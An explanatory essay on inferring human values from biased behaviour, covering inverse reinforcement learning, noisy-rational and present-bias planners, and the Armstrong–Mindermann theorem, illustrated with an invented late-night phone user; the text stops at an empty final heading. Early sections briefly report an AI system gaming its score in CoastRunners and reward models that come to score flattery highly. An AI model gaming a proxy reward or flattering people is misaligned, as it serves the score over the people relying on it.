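# Inferring human values when people are biased, lack self-knowledge and face new situations

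## What value learning is and three ways it goes wrong

Value learning is the task of inferring what a person wants and representing it in a form an AI system can act on. The evidence can be the person's choices, answers to questions, or ratings of an AI system's output. The methods come from machine learning, but many of the hard questions belong to psychology and moral philosophy, because people act against what they say they want and often cannot explain why.

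### Why infer values instead of writing them down

The obvious alternative to learning human values is to write them down, and *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) gives two illustrations of how that fails. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and his wish was granted literally. In the boat-racing computer game CoastRunners, an AI system that had learned to maximise its score went in circles and never finished the course. The wish and the score were both proxies, which match what someone wants in the cases they had in mind but differ from it in others. Gabriel adds that maximising a proxy that is almost right can still be disastrous by the true objective. *Machines learning values* (Petersen, 2020) suggests that because human values seem too complex to program explicitly, the best hope may be a system that learns them.

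Machine learning is good at using data to pick one hypothesis from a vast number, so Shah (2018), in *What is ambitious value learning?*, suggests that data about people might locate a specification that nobody could write by hand. A commenter objected that this only moves the problem, because many different goals fit the same actions. Someone still has to tell the system how to interpret the data, and can get that instruction wrong too. Shah largely agreed. Gabriel reaches a similar conclusion through philosophy, arguing that studying what people do cannot by itself establish what ought to happen, since the people could be mistaken. Designers who infer values from data therefore don't have to write a list of values, but they do need a theory of how values show up in behaviour.

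### Policies, rewards and planners

A few terms make that more exact. In reinforcement learning, an AI system learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. A *reward function* is the rule that assigns the numbers; in value learning it is a score for outcomes or actions that stands for what a person wants. A *policy* is the full description of what someone does in each situation. Between the two sits the *planner*, the procedure, mistakes included, that turns a person's reward function into their policy. With R for the reward function, p for the planner and π for the policy:

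$$\pi = p(R)$$

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function R and looks for a good policy π. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers R from behaviour. Gabriel quotes Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's definition, "the problem of extracting a reward function given observed optimal behaviour". Calling the behaviour "optimal" assumes that the planner makes no mistakes, so that whatever people do is what they want. Without that assumption, π is known but the planner and R are both unknown. To infer R, the designers then need a *model of mistakes*, an assumed or learned planner that is not fully rational.

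Most people who use a chatbot have met the results of a different method, learning from human comparisons. Raters see two outputs for the same request and choose the better one. Developers then fit a *reward model*, a neural network that gives each output a score r, so that the scores predict the choices. A common form is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

The formula predicts an even split when the scores are equal, and predicts that raters choose A 80% of the time when A's score is about 1.4 higher. Finally, the developers train the AI system to produce outputs that score highly. The formula is itself a planner. It assumes that raters usually pick what they value more and slip at random, more often when the options are close. Raters who reliably fall for flattery are not slipping at random, so a reward model fitted to their choices will give flattery a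 high score.

### Ambitious and narrow aims

How accurate the inferred values must be depends on what the system will do with them. Paul Christiano, in Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, describes two ends of a spectrum. At the ambitious end, the system learns someone's preferences over very long-term outcomes well enough to keep pursuing them if the person died tomorrow. It might spend months or years on subgoals the person would never have chosen, because they serve the person's real goals better. At the narrow end, the system learns that someone wants an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anybody, or a bug fixed without new bugs. It corrects only the errors that the person would recognise as errors.

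Shah defines the ambitious aim as learning an explicit function that captures what humans care about, so that a system more capable than any human could maximise it and do better for people than they could for themselves. Shah's *What is narrow value learning?* describes the narrow aim as producing the behaviour people want in one domain, without expecting it to carry over to new circumstances. Imitation is the simplest case. An imitator can copy a person's errors and still match human performance, but a system meant to exceed human performance needs a model of mistakes that can identify those errors.

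Christiano thinks the ambitious aim is theoretically appealing but looks very hard. It requires working out people's preferences on matters where they are unsure and answer simple questions inconsistently, such as how to weigh their own welfare against other people's. It also requires extrapolating those preferences to unforeseen technologies and to population ethics (how to value the number of people who will ever live). Christiano doubts that there is a single "what I want" in many of these cases. Shah studies the ambitious aim assuming unlimited computing power and the ability to put a person in any simulated situation, even with fake memories, and still concludes that it is difficult and probably the wrong target.

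The narrow aim may not be enough. A sufficiently clever machine will make much better long-term plans than humans do, and people will eventually want to use those plans. Christiano replies that the narrow aim can achieve more than it first appears. People have clear instrumental goals, such as staying in effective control of their AI systems and better understanding what they want. A system could apply all its abilities to those goals while continuing to ask questions as circumstances change. It could also help someone deliberate with fewer errors, and their conclusion could then define their longer-term values. This is a good case for starting narrow, but it depends on the system learning a robust notion of "effective control". Christiano also grants that nobody yet understands well how narrow success would bear on controlling superintelligent systems.

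### Maya's phone

Maya, an invented example, scrolls on her phone past midnight on 8 nights out of 10. She says she wants to sleep.

In this situation, her policy is to scroll with probability 0.8 and put the phone down with probability 0.2. Inverse reinforcement learning that assumes she plans without error would infer that she values scrolling more than sleep on most nights, and that some unrecorded difference explains the other two nights. An assistant built on that inference would queue the next video at midnight. Recommendation systems already work roughly this way. *Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment* (Davey, 2018) recounts how, after the academic Zeynep Tufekci watched videos of Trump rallies for research, a YouTube algorithm designed to keep users watching queued white nationalist propaganda to autoplay.

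If the system asks Maya why she keeps scrolling, her answer may be wrong or incomplete. She says she is catching up on the news, which may be true. But she may equally be putting off the next working day, or the feed may simply offer no natural place to stop, and she can't tell which. People can explain their own behaviour fluently and still be wrong. They also leave things out. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), in which the AI developer Anthropic describes how it intends its Claude models to behave, lists "background desiderata" among the things a model should attend to. These are standards that a user holds but might not mention even when asked about their goals. For example, a programmer may want help in the language the code already uses. Similarly, Maya might never think to mention that she wants to stay reachable by her sister.

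Even if Maya knew exactly why she scrolls, she would still disown it. She calls it a bad habit and wishes the phone had less pull on her, which is a *meta-preference*, a preference about her own preferences. A system that relies on what she says will classify the scrolling as a *bias*, a systematic departure of behaviour from what the person wants. But Owain Evans, the researcher whom Davey interviewed, points out that there is little to support this classification. He gives the example of someone who promises to clean the house, then gets a last-minute invitation to a party and cannot resist. "Is this a bias, or your value of living for the moment?" Some lapses follow a pattern that psychologists call time inconsistency, in which what people want their future selves to do differs from what those future selves want when the time comes. Maya at six in the evening disagrees with Maya at midnight,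 but recognising the pattern doesn't settle which of the two to side with. Settling that requires a *normative assumption*, a premise about which behaviour expresses values and which is error. A theorem in the field shows that no amount of observed behaviour can supply this assumption.

Another problem is *distributional shift*, a difference between the situations in which something was learned and those in which it is used. All the evidence about Maya so far concerns one choice, the phone or lights out. She may soon have an assistant that could lock the phone, move the feed to breakfast, read the news aloud in the dark, or generate an endless stream of videos to her exact taste. Reward functions that give points for news, for company, or for not having to think about tomorrow all fit her old nights equally well. They lead to the same choice when the phone is the only alternative to lights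 out, but to different choices once she has the assistant.

### How the difficulties compound

Each difficulty makes the others worse. Suppose Maya scrolls on her phone after midnight because it is the only hour she has to herself, but she says that she does it for the news and that she doesn't really want to. An assistant that trusts both statements might reasonably lock her phone at midnight and deliver a news digest at breakfast. Neither measure gives her time to herself, so she lies awake or turns on the television. Her mistaken explanation had been harmless for years because nobody had acted on it.

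Maya's statement that her late-night scrolling is a bad habit is also a report, and it can be wrong in the same way. She may say it because she believes it on reflection, or because it is the respectable thing to say about phones. If the system uses her statement to sort her behaviour into wants and mistakes, any error in the statement carries over into the sorting. Further observation will not expose the error, because the system will count every late night as another lapse.

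In a discussion of this point beneath Shah's essay, one participant suggested a two-stage procedure. The system would first learn how people want their lives to go while they work out their values, then learn those values only from lives that meet that description. Shah replied that the proposal contains its own model of mistakes, in which people might be mistaken in anything they do except what they say about how they want their lives to go. Shah thought this model was better than most but possibly still wrong, because people say they want freedom from manipulation, yet might have been better off letting an AI system argue with them about what they care about. The participant agreed, adding that he was almost certainly mistaken about how he wanted his own life to go. For Maya, the assumption means trusting what she says at six in the evening over what she does at midnight. Many people would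 assume this, but nothing she has done requires it.

### How developers give AI systems values now

Leading developers build their chatbots by combining human feedback with written principles, and none does it by watching people like Maya and solving for R. The feedback is less visible than the principles. Interconnects' *OpenAI’s Model (behavior) Spec, RLHF transparency, personalization questions* calls preference data a core building block and reward models the next stage. It notes that complex contracts with data vendors often cover preference data, and that companies see more risk than benefit in disclosing reward models.

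The principles are public. Askell and colleagues write that the constitution plays a crucial role in training and directly shapes Claude's behaviour, and Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that Anthropic uses it to produce synthetic training data and rank responses. The document mostly favours judgement over fixed rules because rules often fail to cover every situation. OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, gives a similar reason for the latest revision: models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgement where their instructions give no guidance.

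This is a real change of method, because a language model trained on a great deal of human writing starts with information that a bare reward function over phone use lacks, such as the fact that people regret late nights. But the model still has to infer what Maya values, now during the conversation. Askell and colleagues hold that reliance on Claude is acceptable if it is the kind "a person would endorse on reflection". OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a commitment to optimise for user benefit and not for "non-beneficial time-on-site". Both standards are sensible, but applying either to Maya's hour after midnight requires already knowing whether the hour is good for her or whether she would endorse it.

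The October revision of the Model Spec addresses this tension. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that a model which follows instructions only literally fails in cases nobody anticipated, while one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" risks paternalism. OpenAI wants the model to raise considerations and help the user reflect, without treating its prediction of what they might eventually decide as a decision they have made. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes an example close to Maya's case. A user who has asked ChatGPT to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse later asks for a chocolate fondant. The model should ask one question, and place the order if the user confirms the exception. If the user wants cupcakes for their child's class, the model should order them without asking.

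Asking people to confirm a request and then following their answer respects their authority over their own lives, but it can misjudge what they want because their choice in the moment overrides what they asked for earlier. Suppose Maya tells her assistant to keep her off the feed after midnight, then asks for the feed at half past twelve, and the assistant asks whether she is sure. If she confirms as readily as she used to scroll, she will be back to using the feed after midnight 8 nights out of 10. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and so teach little about difficult cases, and the cupcake example does seem to be one of them.

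Models also have to interpret written principles, and their training shapes how they do it. In August 2025 OpenAI compared the public's rankings of model answers with those of a model it had told simply to apply the Spec. It called the Spec "inherently underspecified" and said that the ranking model's earlier training on data related to human preferences had probably influenced its interpretation. So when raters misreport their preferences, or reward answers against their own better judgement, those errors can affect how a model interprets a text written partly to correct them. Writing a principle down also doesn't ensure that a model follows it in new situations. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI says that its current models do not yet fully reflect the updated Spec and that it is exploring new training methods to help them internalise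 the principles.

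## Inferring values from behaviour with a model of mistakes

With both Maya's planner p and her reward function R unknown, the usual way forward is to guess the two together and let her choices decide between the guesses. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising the probability of a hypothesis when evidence comes in, turns this into a procedure:

1. List candidate reward functions and candidate planners, and give each pair a starting probability (its prior).
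2. For each pair, work out how probable it makes every choice the person actually made, and multiply those probabilities together. The product is the pair's likelihood.
3. Multiply each prior by its likelihood and rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

$$P(R, p \mid \text{choices}) \propto P(\text{choices} \mid R, p)\, P(R)\, P(p)$$

If Maya scrolls on her phone on eight of ten nights, a pair that gives scrolling an 80% chance each night has a likelihood of 0.8⁸ × 0.2², or about 0.0067. A pair that gives it a 50% chance has a likelihood of 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. If these were the only two candidates and were equally probable beforehand, the 80% pair would have a probability of about 87% after the ten nights.

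Many pairs predict exactly 80% but imply different things about what Maya wants. Her ten nights are equally likely under all of them, so Bayes' rule leaves the pairs' relative probabilities the same as in the prior.

### The noisy-rational model

A planner that never errs is no use in step 2. If Maya prefers scrolling and plans perfectly, the two nights she put the phone down have probability zero, and a single slip rules the hypothesis out. Designers therefore need planners that allow for error, and the most common one is the noisy-rational or *Boltzmann* model:

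$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\beta R(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta R(a')}}$$

The chance of choosing option a grows with the exponential of β times its reward. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β rises they pick the best option more reliably. With two options and β = 1, developers use this formula to fit reward models to raters' comparisons. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) calls it the standard assumption in that work, and notes that the usual approach treats β as one fixed number for the overall noisiness of human feedback.

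Maya scrolls on 80% of nights, so her odds of scrolling rather than sleeping are 4 to 1. If β = 1, the inferred reward for scrolling is higher than the reward for sleep by the natural logarithm of 4, or 1.39. If β = 2, the difference in reward is 0.69, because her choices determine only the product of β and the difference. Rewards inferred this way are therefore measured relative to the noise in the person's choices. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) fixes the scale by making the sizes of its main preference weights add up to 1.

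A more serious limitation of the Boltzmann model is that, for any β above zero, the option someone chooses more often must be the one with the higher reward. The model allows for occasional mistakes but not for mistakes on most nights, so it can't treat Maya's scrolling on 8 nights out of 10 as a mistake. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict that person's behaviour very well and still get their values wrong. The Boltzmann model also doesn't cover people who are still finding out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that it describes an inability to optimise, not learning or exploration. If Maya tries a new app for a week out of curiosity, the model counts that week as evidence that she values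 the app.

### Present bias

The reward from scrolling is immediate, while most of the benefit of sleep comes the next day. *Present bias* is the tendency to put extra weight on immediate outcomes. In its simplest form, a person multiplies the value of every delayed reward by the same factor below 1 and counts immediate rewards in full.

Suppose Maya's factor is one third, sleep is worth 5 to her, and scrolling is worth 3.05. At midnight she weighs scrolling at its full 3.05 but sleep at only 5/3, or 1.67. The difference is 1.38, and with β = 1 she scrolls on 80% of nights. The prediction is the same as before, but in this model sleep is worth more to her than scrolling.

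These numbers are one point on a line. With a factor of one third, any values that satisfy

$$R(\text{scroll}) = 1.39 + \tfrac{1}{3} R(\text{sleep})$$

give 80%. If sleep is worth less than 2.08, scrolling is still the better option by her own lights, and if sleep is worth more than that, the ranking flips. So even designers who somehow knew Maya's planner exactly, and who watched her every midnight for years, could not tell which of the two she values more.

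A factor of one third is a strong bias. *A Meta-Analysis of Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, which covers 86 studies, estimates the factor at about 0.94 for money and 0.75 for other rewards. With a factor of 0.75, Maya's 80% could be consistent with a preference for sleep only if sleep were worth more than about 5.5 to her. That is large relative to the noise in her choices, since she would choose something worth 5.5 right away over something worth nothing 99.6% of the time. A night's sleep may well be worth that much, but this needs a separate argument, because ordinary present bias doesn't reverse the ranking by itself.

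### A choice made a day ahead

Watching Maya on more midnights won't show whether she has a present bias, but asking her to choose in advance can. Suppose the assistant asks her today whether it should lock her phone at midnight tomorrow. Both rewards now lie in the future. If she has no present bias, she should still choose scrolling 80% of the time. If her factor is one third, she discounts both rewards equally, to 1.02 for scrolling and 1.67 for sleep, and she should choose scrolling only about 34% of the time.

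| Account of Maya | Scrolling | Sleep | Scrolls at midnight | Chooses scrolling a day ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No present bias | 1.39 more than sleep | – | 80% | 80% |
| Delayed rewards cut to a third | 3.05 | 5 | 80% | 34% |
| Delayed rewards cut to a half | 4.07 | 5.37 | 80% | 34% |

On any given day, she asks to lock the phone with probability 0.20 if she has no present bias and 0.66 if her factor is one third. Starting from even odds, one request raises the probability of present bias to about 77%. If she asks on seven days out of ten, present bias becomes more than 300 times as likely as no present bias.

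In the bottom row of the table, a factor of one half with slightly different rewards produces the same two percentages. We can tell from her advance choices which option she ranks higher, since the same factor multiplies both rewards and can't change their order, but we can't tell how strong the pull of the phone is. Estimating that requires choices at other dates and other stakes. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, collected such choices from 100 people over seven weeks. Participants chose how many dull transcription tasks to do at various wages, either immediately or on later dates. They wanted 10–12% fewer tasks when the work was immediate, which gave an estimated factor of 0.83.

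Maya could also show this reversal without being biased. Perhaps scrolling is slightly better for her on four nights out of five, but on the fifth she has an early start and lack of sleep would ruin the next day. If she can't tell in advance which night is which, it is sensible to lock the phone every night, and also sensible to scroll on most nights once she knows her plans. To rule out this explanation, the assistant would have to ask her on days when she already knows the next day's schedule.

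*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) reports an experiment close to Maya's case. About 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded their screen time. The app let a random group set daily limits for each of their other apps, with any change taking effect the next day. Nobody paid them to use the limits, but 78% of the group set limits that constrained them and kept using them until the end. Over 12 weeks, access to the feature cut their use of social media, web browsers and YouTube by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. On average, they were willing to give up $4.20 for three more weeks of access. People with no self-control problem would have little reason to pay for a tool that can only restrict their options.

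Allcott and colleagues needed a model of the person to estimate from these choices how much use is unwanted. They also paid a separate random group $2.50 for every hour of reduced use. That group used their phones less for weeks after the payments stopped, so the model includes habit as well as temptation. In the model, self-control problems account for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. This is more than double the direct effect of the limits, because giving in to temptation now also strengthens the habit. The figure is an average, and it depends on assumptions about the shape of demand and how quickly habits fade. According to Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's *Digital addiction* (2026), a brief on the same experiment, self-control problems account for less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%, so an assistant that applied the average to everyone would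 be wrong about both groups.

### Naive and sophisticated planners

People with present bias may or may not expect it to affect their future choices. Evans and colleagues model the bias with *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a person divides the value of a reward d steps away by 1 + kd, where a higher k means more impatience. Such a person may take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. When day 30 arrives, they would switch to preferring the $100. A *naive* planner doesn't predict this switch and plans as though their future self will share today's priorities, while a *sophisticated* planner predicts it and plans around it.

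*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) illustrates the difference with a gym membership. Buying the membership has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the benefit afterwards has a reward of 30. With k = 1, the whole plan looks worthwhile from home, because its value is −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1. Once the person has paid and is standing in the gym, the value of exercising is −16 + 30/2 = −1, and they would rather leave. The paper compares three planners who all have this reward function. The naive planner buys the membership and goes home without exercising. The sophisticated planner foresees this and never buys it. The third, which the paper adds, is a *resolute* planner, who sticks to the original plan, buys the membership and exercises.

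Evans and colleagues set up a similar problem on a small street map with doughnut shops, a vegetarian cafe and a noodle shop. Alice takes the shortest route towards the cafe but stops to eat at a doughnut shop on the way. If she plans well, her route makes no sense whichever place she prefers, because another branch of the doughnut shop was closer to where she started. Her route can be explained if she is naive, since she could have set out for the cafe and given in when the doughnuts were near. Beth, who has similar tastes but is sophisticated, takes a longer route to the cafe to avoid the tempting shop.

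The program then works backwards from the route to the person. Each candidate person is a combination of preferences, beliefs about which places are open, a discount rate, a noise level and a type (unbiased, naive or sophisticated). Every restaurant has an immediate reward and a delayed one, so doughnuts can be tempting at close range without being better overall. The program computes the probability of the observed route under each combination and applies Bayes' rule to all the combinations at once. From Alice's walk, it infers that either her choices are very noisy or she is naive. If she is naive, she must value the cafe more than the doughnuts, because she headed for it, but not much more, or she would have walked past the doughnuts.

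In the most striking case, a person goes out three times and ends up with doughnuts twice. A model without time inconsistency implies that the person prefers doughnuts, and can explain the third outing only as noise. The full model gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the vegetarian cafe, and this rises if one assumes in advance that people are less noisy. The long detour on the third outing is hard to explain unless the person was avoiding temptation, which makes it more likely that they gave in to temptation on the other two.

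Is that the right inference? Nobody can look up the true preferences of an invented diner, so Evans and colleagues asked people to judge the same routes:

- In one experiment, 120 people learned that the diner knew the area, saw two earlier trips that suggested a taste for the cafe, and then rated four explanations. They gave the highest ratings to giving in to temptation for Alice's route and to avoiding it for Beth's.
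- In another, people saw no earlier trips and didn't know what the diner knew. They wrote their own explanations, 31 people for a version of Alice's route and 40 for a version of Beth's.
- In the last, 50 people saw the three outings, and 54% of them inferred a preference for the cafe, against the model's 0.59.

The 54% is weaker support than it looks. Its margin of error is 7 points either way, so it is compatible with an even split. It also measures the share of people who gave a particular answer, while 0.59 is one model's degree of confidence. It does show that people don't simply assume the most frequent choice is the favourite; if they did, most would have picked the doughnuts.

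The free explanations are more informative, because more than one explanation remained plausible for each route. Perhaps Alice didn't know that the nearer doughnut shop was open, or liked the further one better, or gave in to temptation. Perhaps Beth was heading for the noodle shop, found it closed and settled for the cafe. The model and the human judges agreed on the three most plausible kinds of explanation for each route, and both ranked false beliefs and plain preferences above time inconsistency. Temptation ranks lower because it explains Alice's route only if her rewards fall within a narrow range, and Bayes' rule favours explanations that work across a wider range. So a system that sees only a few of someone's choices will tend to mistake a lapse for a preference or a false belief, even when its model includes temptation.

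Agreement with human judges is also a limited test. If most people misjudge what doughnut eaters want in the same way, the model would score well by making the same mistake. Evans and colleagues list finding an alternative standard as a priority.

Real people also seem to fall between the naive and sophisticated types. Augenblick and Rabin found evidence against substantial sophistication in their transcription workers. In a newer, similar experiment, Cerrone (2026) reports that participants did 14% fewer tasks when the work was immediate and had predicted 10% fewer, so they foresaw most of their bias. The phone users who had no access to limits underestimated their future use by about 4%. A planner family with only two types would have to treat such people as either naive or sophisticated, so a sliding scale would work better.

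### Varied situations

Even when Maya's planner was known, her choices at midnight were not enough to determine whether she ranked sleep above scrolling. Skalse and Abate prove a general version of this for people who discount hyperbolically. In almost any single environment with a limited number of steps, even if the designers have unlimited data, the person's complete policy and the correct planner, at least two reward functions will produce identical behaviour but recommend different actions to someone with consistent time preferences. An assistant that wants to help Maya do what she would do without present bias needs to know which of these reward functions is hers, and it can't learn that from her behaviour in that environment alone.

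Observing a person in several environments can reduce the ambiguity, as the day-ahead choice did for Maya. The most useful environments are those where rival explanations of her behaviour predict different choices. If she faces the same two options at the same hour every night, we learn little more from a thousand nights than from ten. Changing when the rewards arrive tests for present bias. Offering her the news without the feed, or company without the phone, tests what she gets out of scrolling.

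Language models are convenient subjects for this kind of design because researchers can put them in as many situations as they like. Abels and colleagues had three of them play three games about contributing to a common good or sharing a resource, with 500 scenarios per game that varied the payoffs, the partner's strategy and the number of rounds. They repeated 100 of the scenarios ten times each. Researchers can use the repeats to measure how much a player's choices vary in the same situation, and the full range of scenarios to infer how it trades one goal against another. A low contribution could mean that the player cares little about others, that it doesn't plan ahead, or that it discounts later benefits. Researchers can tell which only by using scenarios where these explanations predict different choices.

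Logs of everyday life are rarely so well designed. Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on how inverse reinforcement learning can go wrong, note that services such as Facebook or Google may have years of data on one person, but only about what happens online. They might record a student reading course notes most days but miss the exam and the internship that made the reading worthwhile. Similarly, Maya's phone would record all her scrolling but not how she felt at work the next morning.

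### A planner family that contains the truth

Bayes' rule can only compare the candidates on the list. If the true planner is missing, the probabilities still add up to 1, and the procedure can give a very high probability to the wrong candidate that best fits the behaviour. The assumed model then suffers from *misspecification*, which means it cannot represent how the person really chooses.

Steinhardt and Evans consider a case of procrastination. A woman has nine days to finish a tedious paper. The work has a utility of −1 for her, finishing brings a reward of unknown size, and submitting early is very slightly better. A perfect planner would therefore do the work on the first day or never. She puts it off until the last day, as people do with things they care about. After she has waited six days, an algorithm that allows only for Boltzmann noise assigns a very high probability to the paper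 being worth less to her than the effort. When she then writes it, the algorithm attributes her behaviour mostly to noise, and its estimate of the reward returns to roughly where it started. An algorithm that also allows for hyperbolic discounting never assigns a high probability to the paper being worth less than the effort.

Leaving a person's mistaken beliefs out of the model causes the same problem as leaving out their biases. If someone walks to a cafe without knowing that it has closed, an algorithm that assumes they knew will infer that they wanted a walk. The algorithm also needs the right list of possible actions. If the list wrongly includes Maya silencing her phone, the algorithm may infer that she likes the notifications.

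Checking a model's predictions is a weaker safeguard than one would hope, because a model can predict behaviour well and still get the person's values wrong. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which this person enjoys boring tasks will predict their actions correctly 99% of the time, while a model that includes the goal but gets a few details of the plan wrong may well score lower. Still, richer models often predict better. Abels and colleagues predicted new choices better when they estimated preferences and imperfections together than when they assumed near-perfect planning, and their estimates from one game generally carried over to the others.

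Their study also allowed a rough check that studies of people lack, because they had instructed the language models to hold particular priorities. In each game, the inferred priorities followed the instructions closely overall, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.92. But for models told to care only about the environment, the average inferred environmental weight was 0.99 in one game and 0.42 in another. Either the instruction affected behaviour differently in the two games, or the choices there could not separate the motives, or the planner family was missing something. The choices alone aren't enough to tell which.

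Any list of planners for human beings is probably incomplete. Skalse and Abate, in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, say that the real relation between people's preferences and their behaviour is much more complex than any model in current use. A larger family of planners, with more biases, more kinds of false belief and more degrees of foresight, is more likely to include the true one, but each added planner can also explain away behaviour that was not a mistake. For example, a family broad enough to include every way Maya might be failing to sleep also includes a planner under which she wants to scroll and fails to on two nights out of ten.

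## Why behaviour alone cannot separate values from mistakes

A thought experiment by Christiano suggests that gathering more data would not settle which planner is right. In the *easy goal inference problem*, designers have unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. They must find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano considers even this version wide open.

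For Maya, the table would cover every midnight, every mood and every phone she might own. An assistant that had it could predict her perfectly, but if it only imitated her, it would choose scrolling on 8 nights out of 10. To go beyond imitation, it needs a model of mistakes, which Christiano calls "the main affair". The usual machine learning method of choosing the model that predicts best can't supply one, because every model that reproduces the table predicts equally well.

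Christiano grants that the problem is solvable in narrow domains. When people drive from one place to another, they act almost rationally, and a simple model of their errors is about right. But when they design a city or run a company, it isn't clear that there is any good answer to what a "perfect" human would do. If the brain is optimising anything, it is most likely reproductive success, which is not what people trying to infer human values want to find.

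### Any reward function fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a theorem that formalises this worry in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They assume that the AI system already knows the person's policy π and the environment exactly, so it can learn nothing more by watching. It has to find a planner p, which can be any rule for turning reward functions into policies, and a reward function R with values between −1 and 1. The pair must be *compatible* with the policy, meaning that p(R) = π.

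Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner outputs π when given R. The proof uses a planner that outputs π whatever reward function it is given.

Suppose that at midnight Maya really wants to count her ceiling tiles. Some planner turns that desire into scrolling on 8 nights out of 10. Her behaviour can therefore rule out a reward function only in combination with a particular planner. Armstrong and Mindermann connect this to David Hume's argument that no description of what is can establish what ought to be without a further premise.

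How badly could an assistant do if it picked a reward function anyway? *Regret* measures how far its policy α falls short of the best one, by the standard of the true reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a bound that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for AI systems whose reward signal is corrupted:

$$\max_{R} \text{Reg}(\alpha, R) \;\geq\; \tfrac{1}{2} \max_{\alpha', R} \text{Reg}(\alpha', R)$$

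Whatever the assistant does, some reward function makes its regret at least half of the worst possible. This follows from comparing a reward function R with its negative, −R. Under R, the assistant's regret is the best achievable total reward minus the total its policy earns. Under −R, its regret is that same earned total minus the worst achievable total, both measured by R. The two regrets add up to the difference between the best and worst totals, which is the largest possible regret under either function, so at least one of them is at least half of that maximum.

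Suppose the assistant can either lock Maya's phone, so that she sleeps, or queue the next video, so that she scrolls. Either sleep is worth 1 and scrolling −1, or the reverse. Locking the phone has a regret of 0 in the first case and 2 in the second, and queueing the video has the reverse. If the assistant tosses a coin, its expected regret is 1 in both cases, and no strategy can guarantee a lower expected regret. This is a worst-case bound, so it applies only to an assistant with no information about which reward functions are plausible.

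### Why simplicity may not help

A planner that turns a love of ceiling tiles into late-night scrolling sounds contrived. The standard response to such hypotheses in machine learning is to give simpler ones a higher prior probability, a formal version of Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. Under a prior of this kind, each extra bit halves a hypothesis's probability.

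Their main result is that some absurd explanations are very simple. They call three compatible pairs *degenerate*:

- an indifferent planner, which puts out the person's policy whatever the reward function is, with a reward of zero for everything
- a greedy planner, which picks the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else
- an anti-greedy planner, which picks the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else

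The theorem uses policies without randomness, so we can treat Maya's ten nights as ten separate situations and suppose the assistant knows what she does in each. The table lists five explanations that fit her behaviour perfectly: the three degenerate pairs, a sensible explanation and its reverse.

| Planner | What Maya wants | What an assistant with this reward function would do |
|---|---|---|
| Does what Maya does, whatever the reward | Nothing | Anything, since all outcomes are worth the same |
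| Picks the highest reward | Whatever she does | Run the feed on the eight nights and turn out the lights on the other two |
| Picks the lowest reward | Anything except what she does | Lock the phone on the eight nights and keep her awake on the other two |
| Overweights immediate rewards, but resists on two particular nights | Sleep more than scrolling | Help her sleep every night |
| Flips the sign of every reward, then plans as in the row above | Scrolling more than sleep | Keep her scrolling every night |

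The assistant in the anti-greedy row looks helpful on eight nights, but only by accident. It would also stop her from eating lunch and ringing her sister, because she does those things too.

The argument that the degenerate pairs are simple has three steps:

1. Anyone who has a compatible pair can compute the policy by applying the planner to the reward function, which takes very little extra code. So no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy.
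2. Anyone who has the policy can build each degenerate pair with very little extra code. For example, the greedy pair needs only a loop over the available actions and a check for whether the policy picks each one.
3. Each degenerate pair is therefore longer than the simplest compatible pair by at most a small constant, c.

The reversed explanation is about as simple as the sensible one, for a different reason. We can reverse any compatible pair by putting a minus sign in front of the reward function and another inside the planner. The two signs cancel, so the behaviour stays the same, and they barely lengthen the program. But an assistant acting on the reversed reward function would keep Maya up instead of helping her sleep.

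Armstrong and Mindermann show that counting running time as well as program length doesn't exclude these pairs. The indifferent planner runs about as fast as the policy itself. The greedy pair looks slow because it runs the policy once for every available action, but its planner can be almost as fast as the policy if it can read the reward function's code, since it can then find the policy there and run it once. Requiring only the planner or only the reward function to be simple also fails, because the greedy pair has a very simple planner and the indifferent pair has the simplest possible reward function. Requiring the two to be about equally complex fails too, because one can use the indifferent pair in some situations and the greedy pair in the rest.

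### What is proved and what is conjectured

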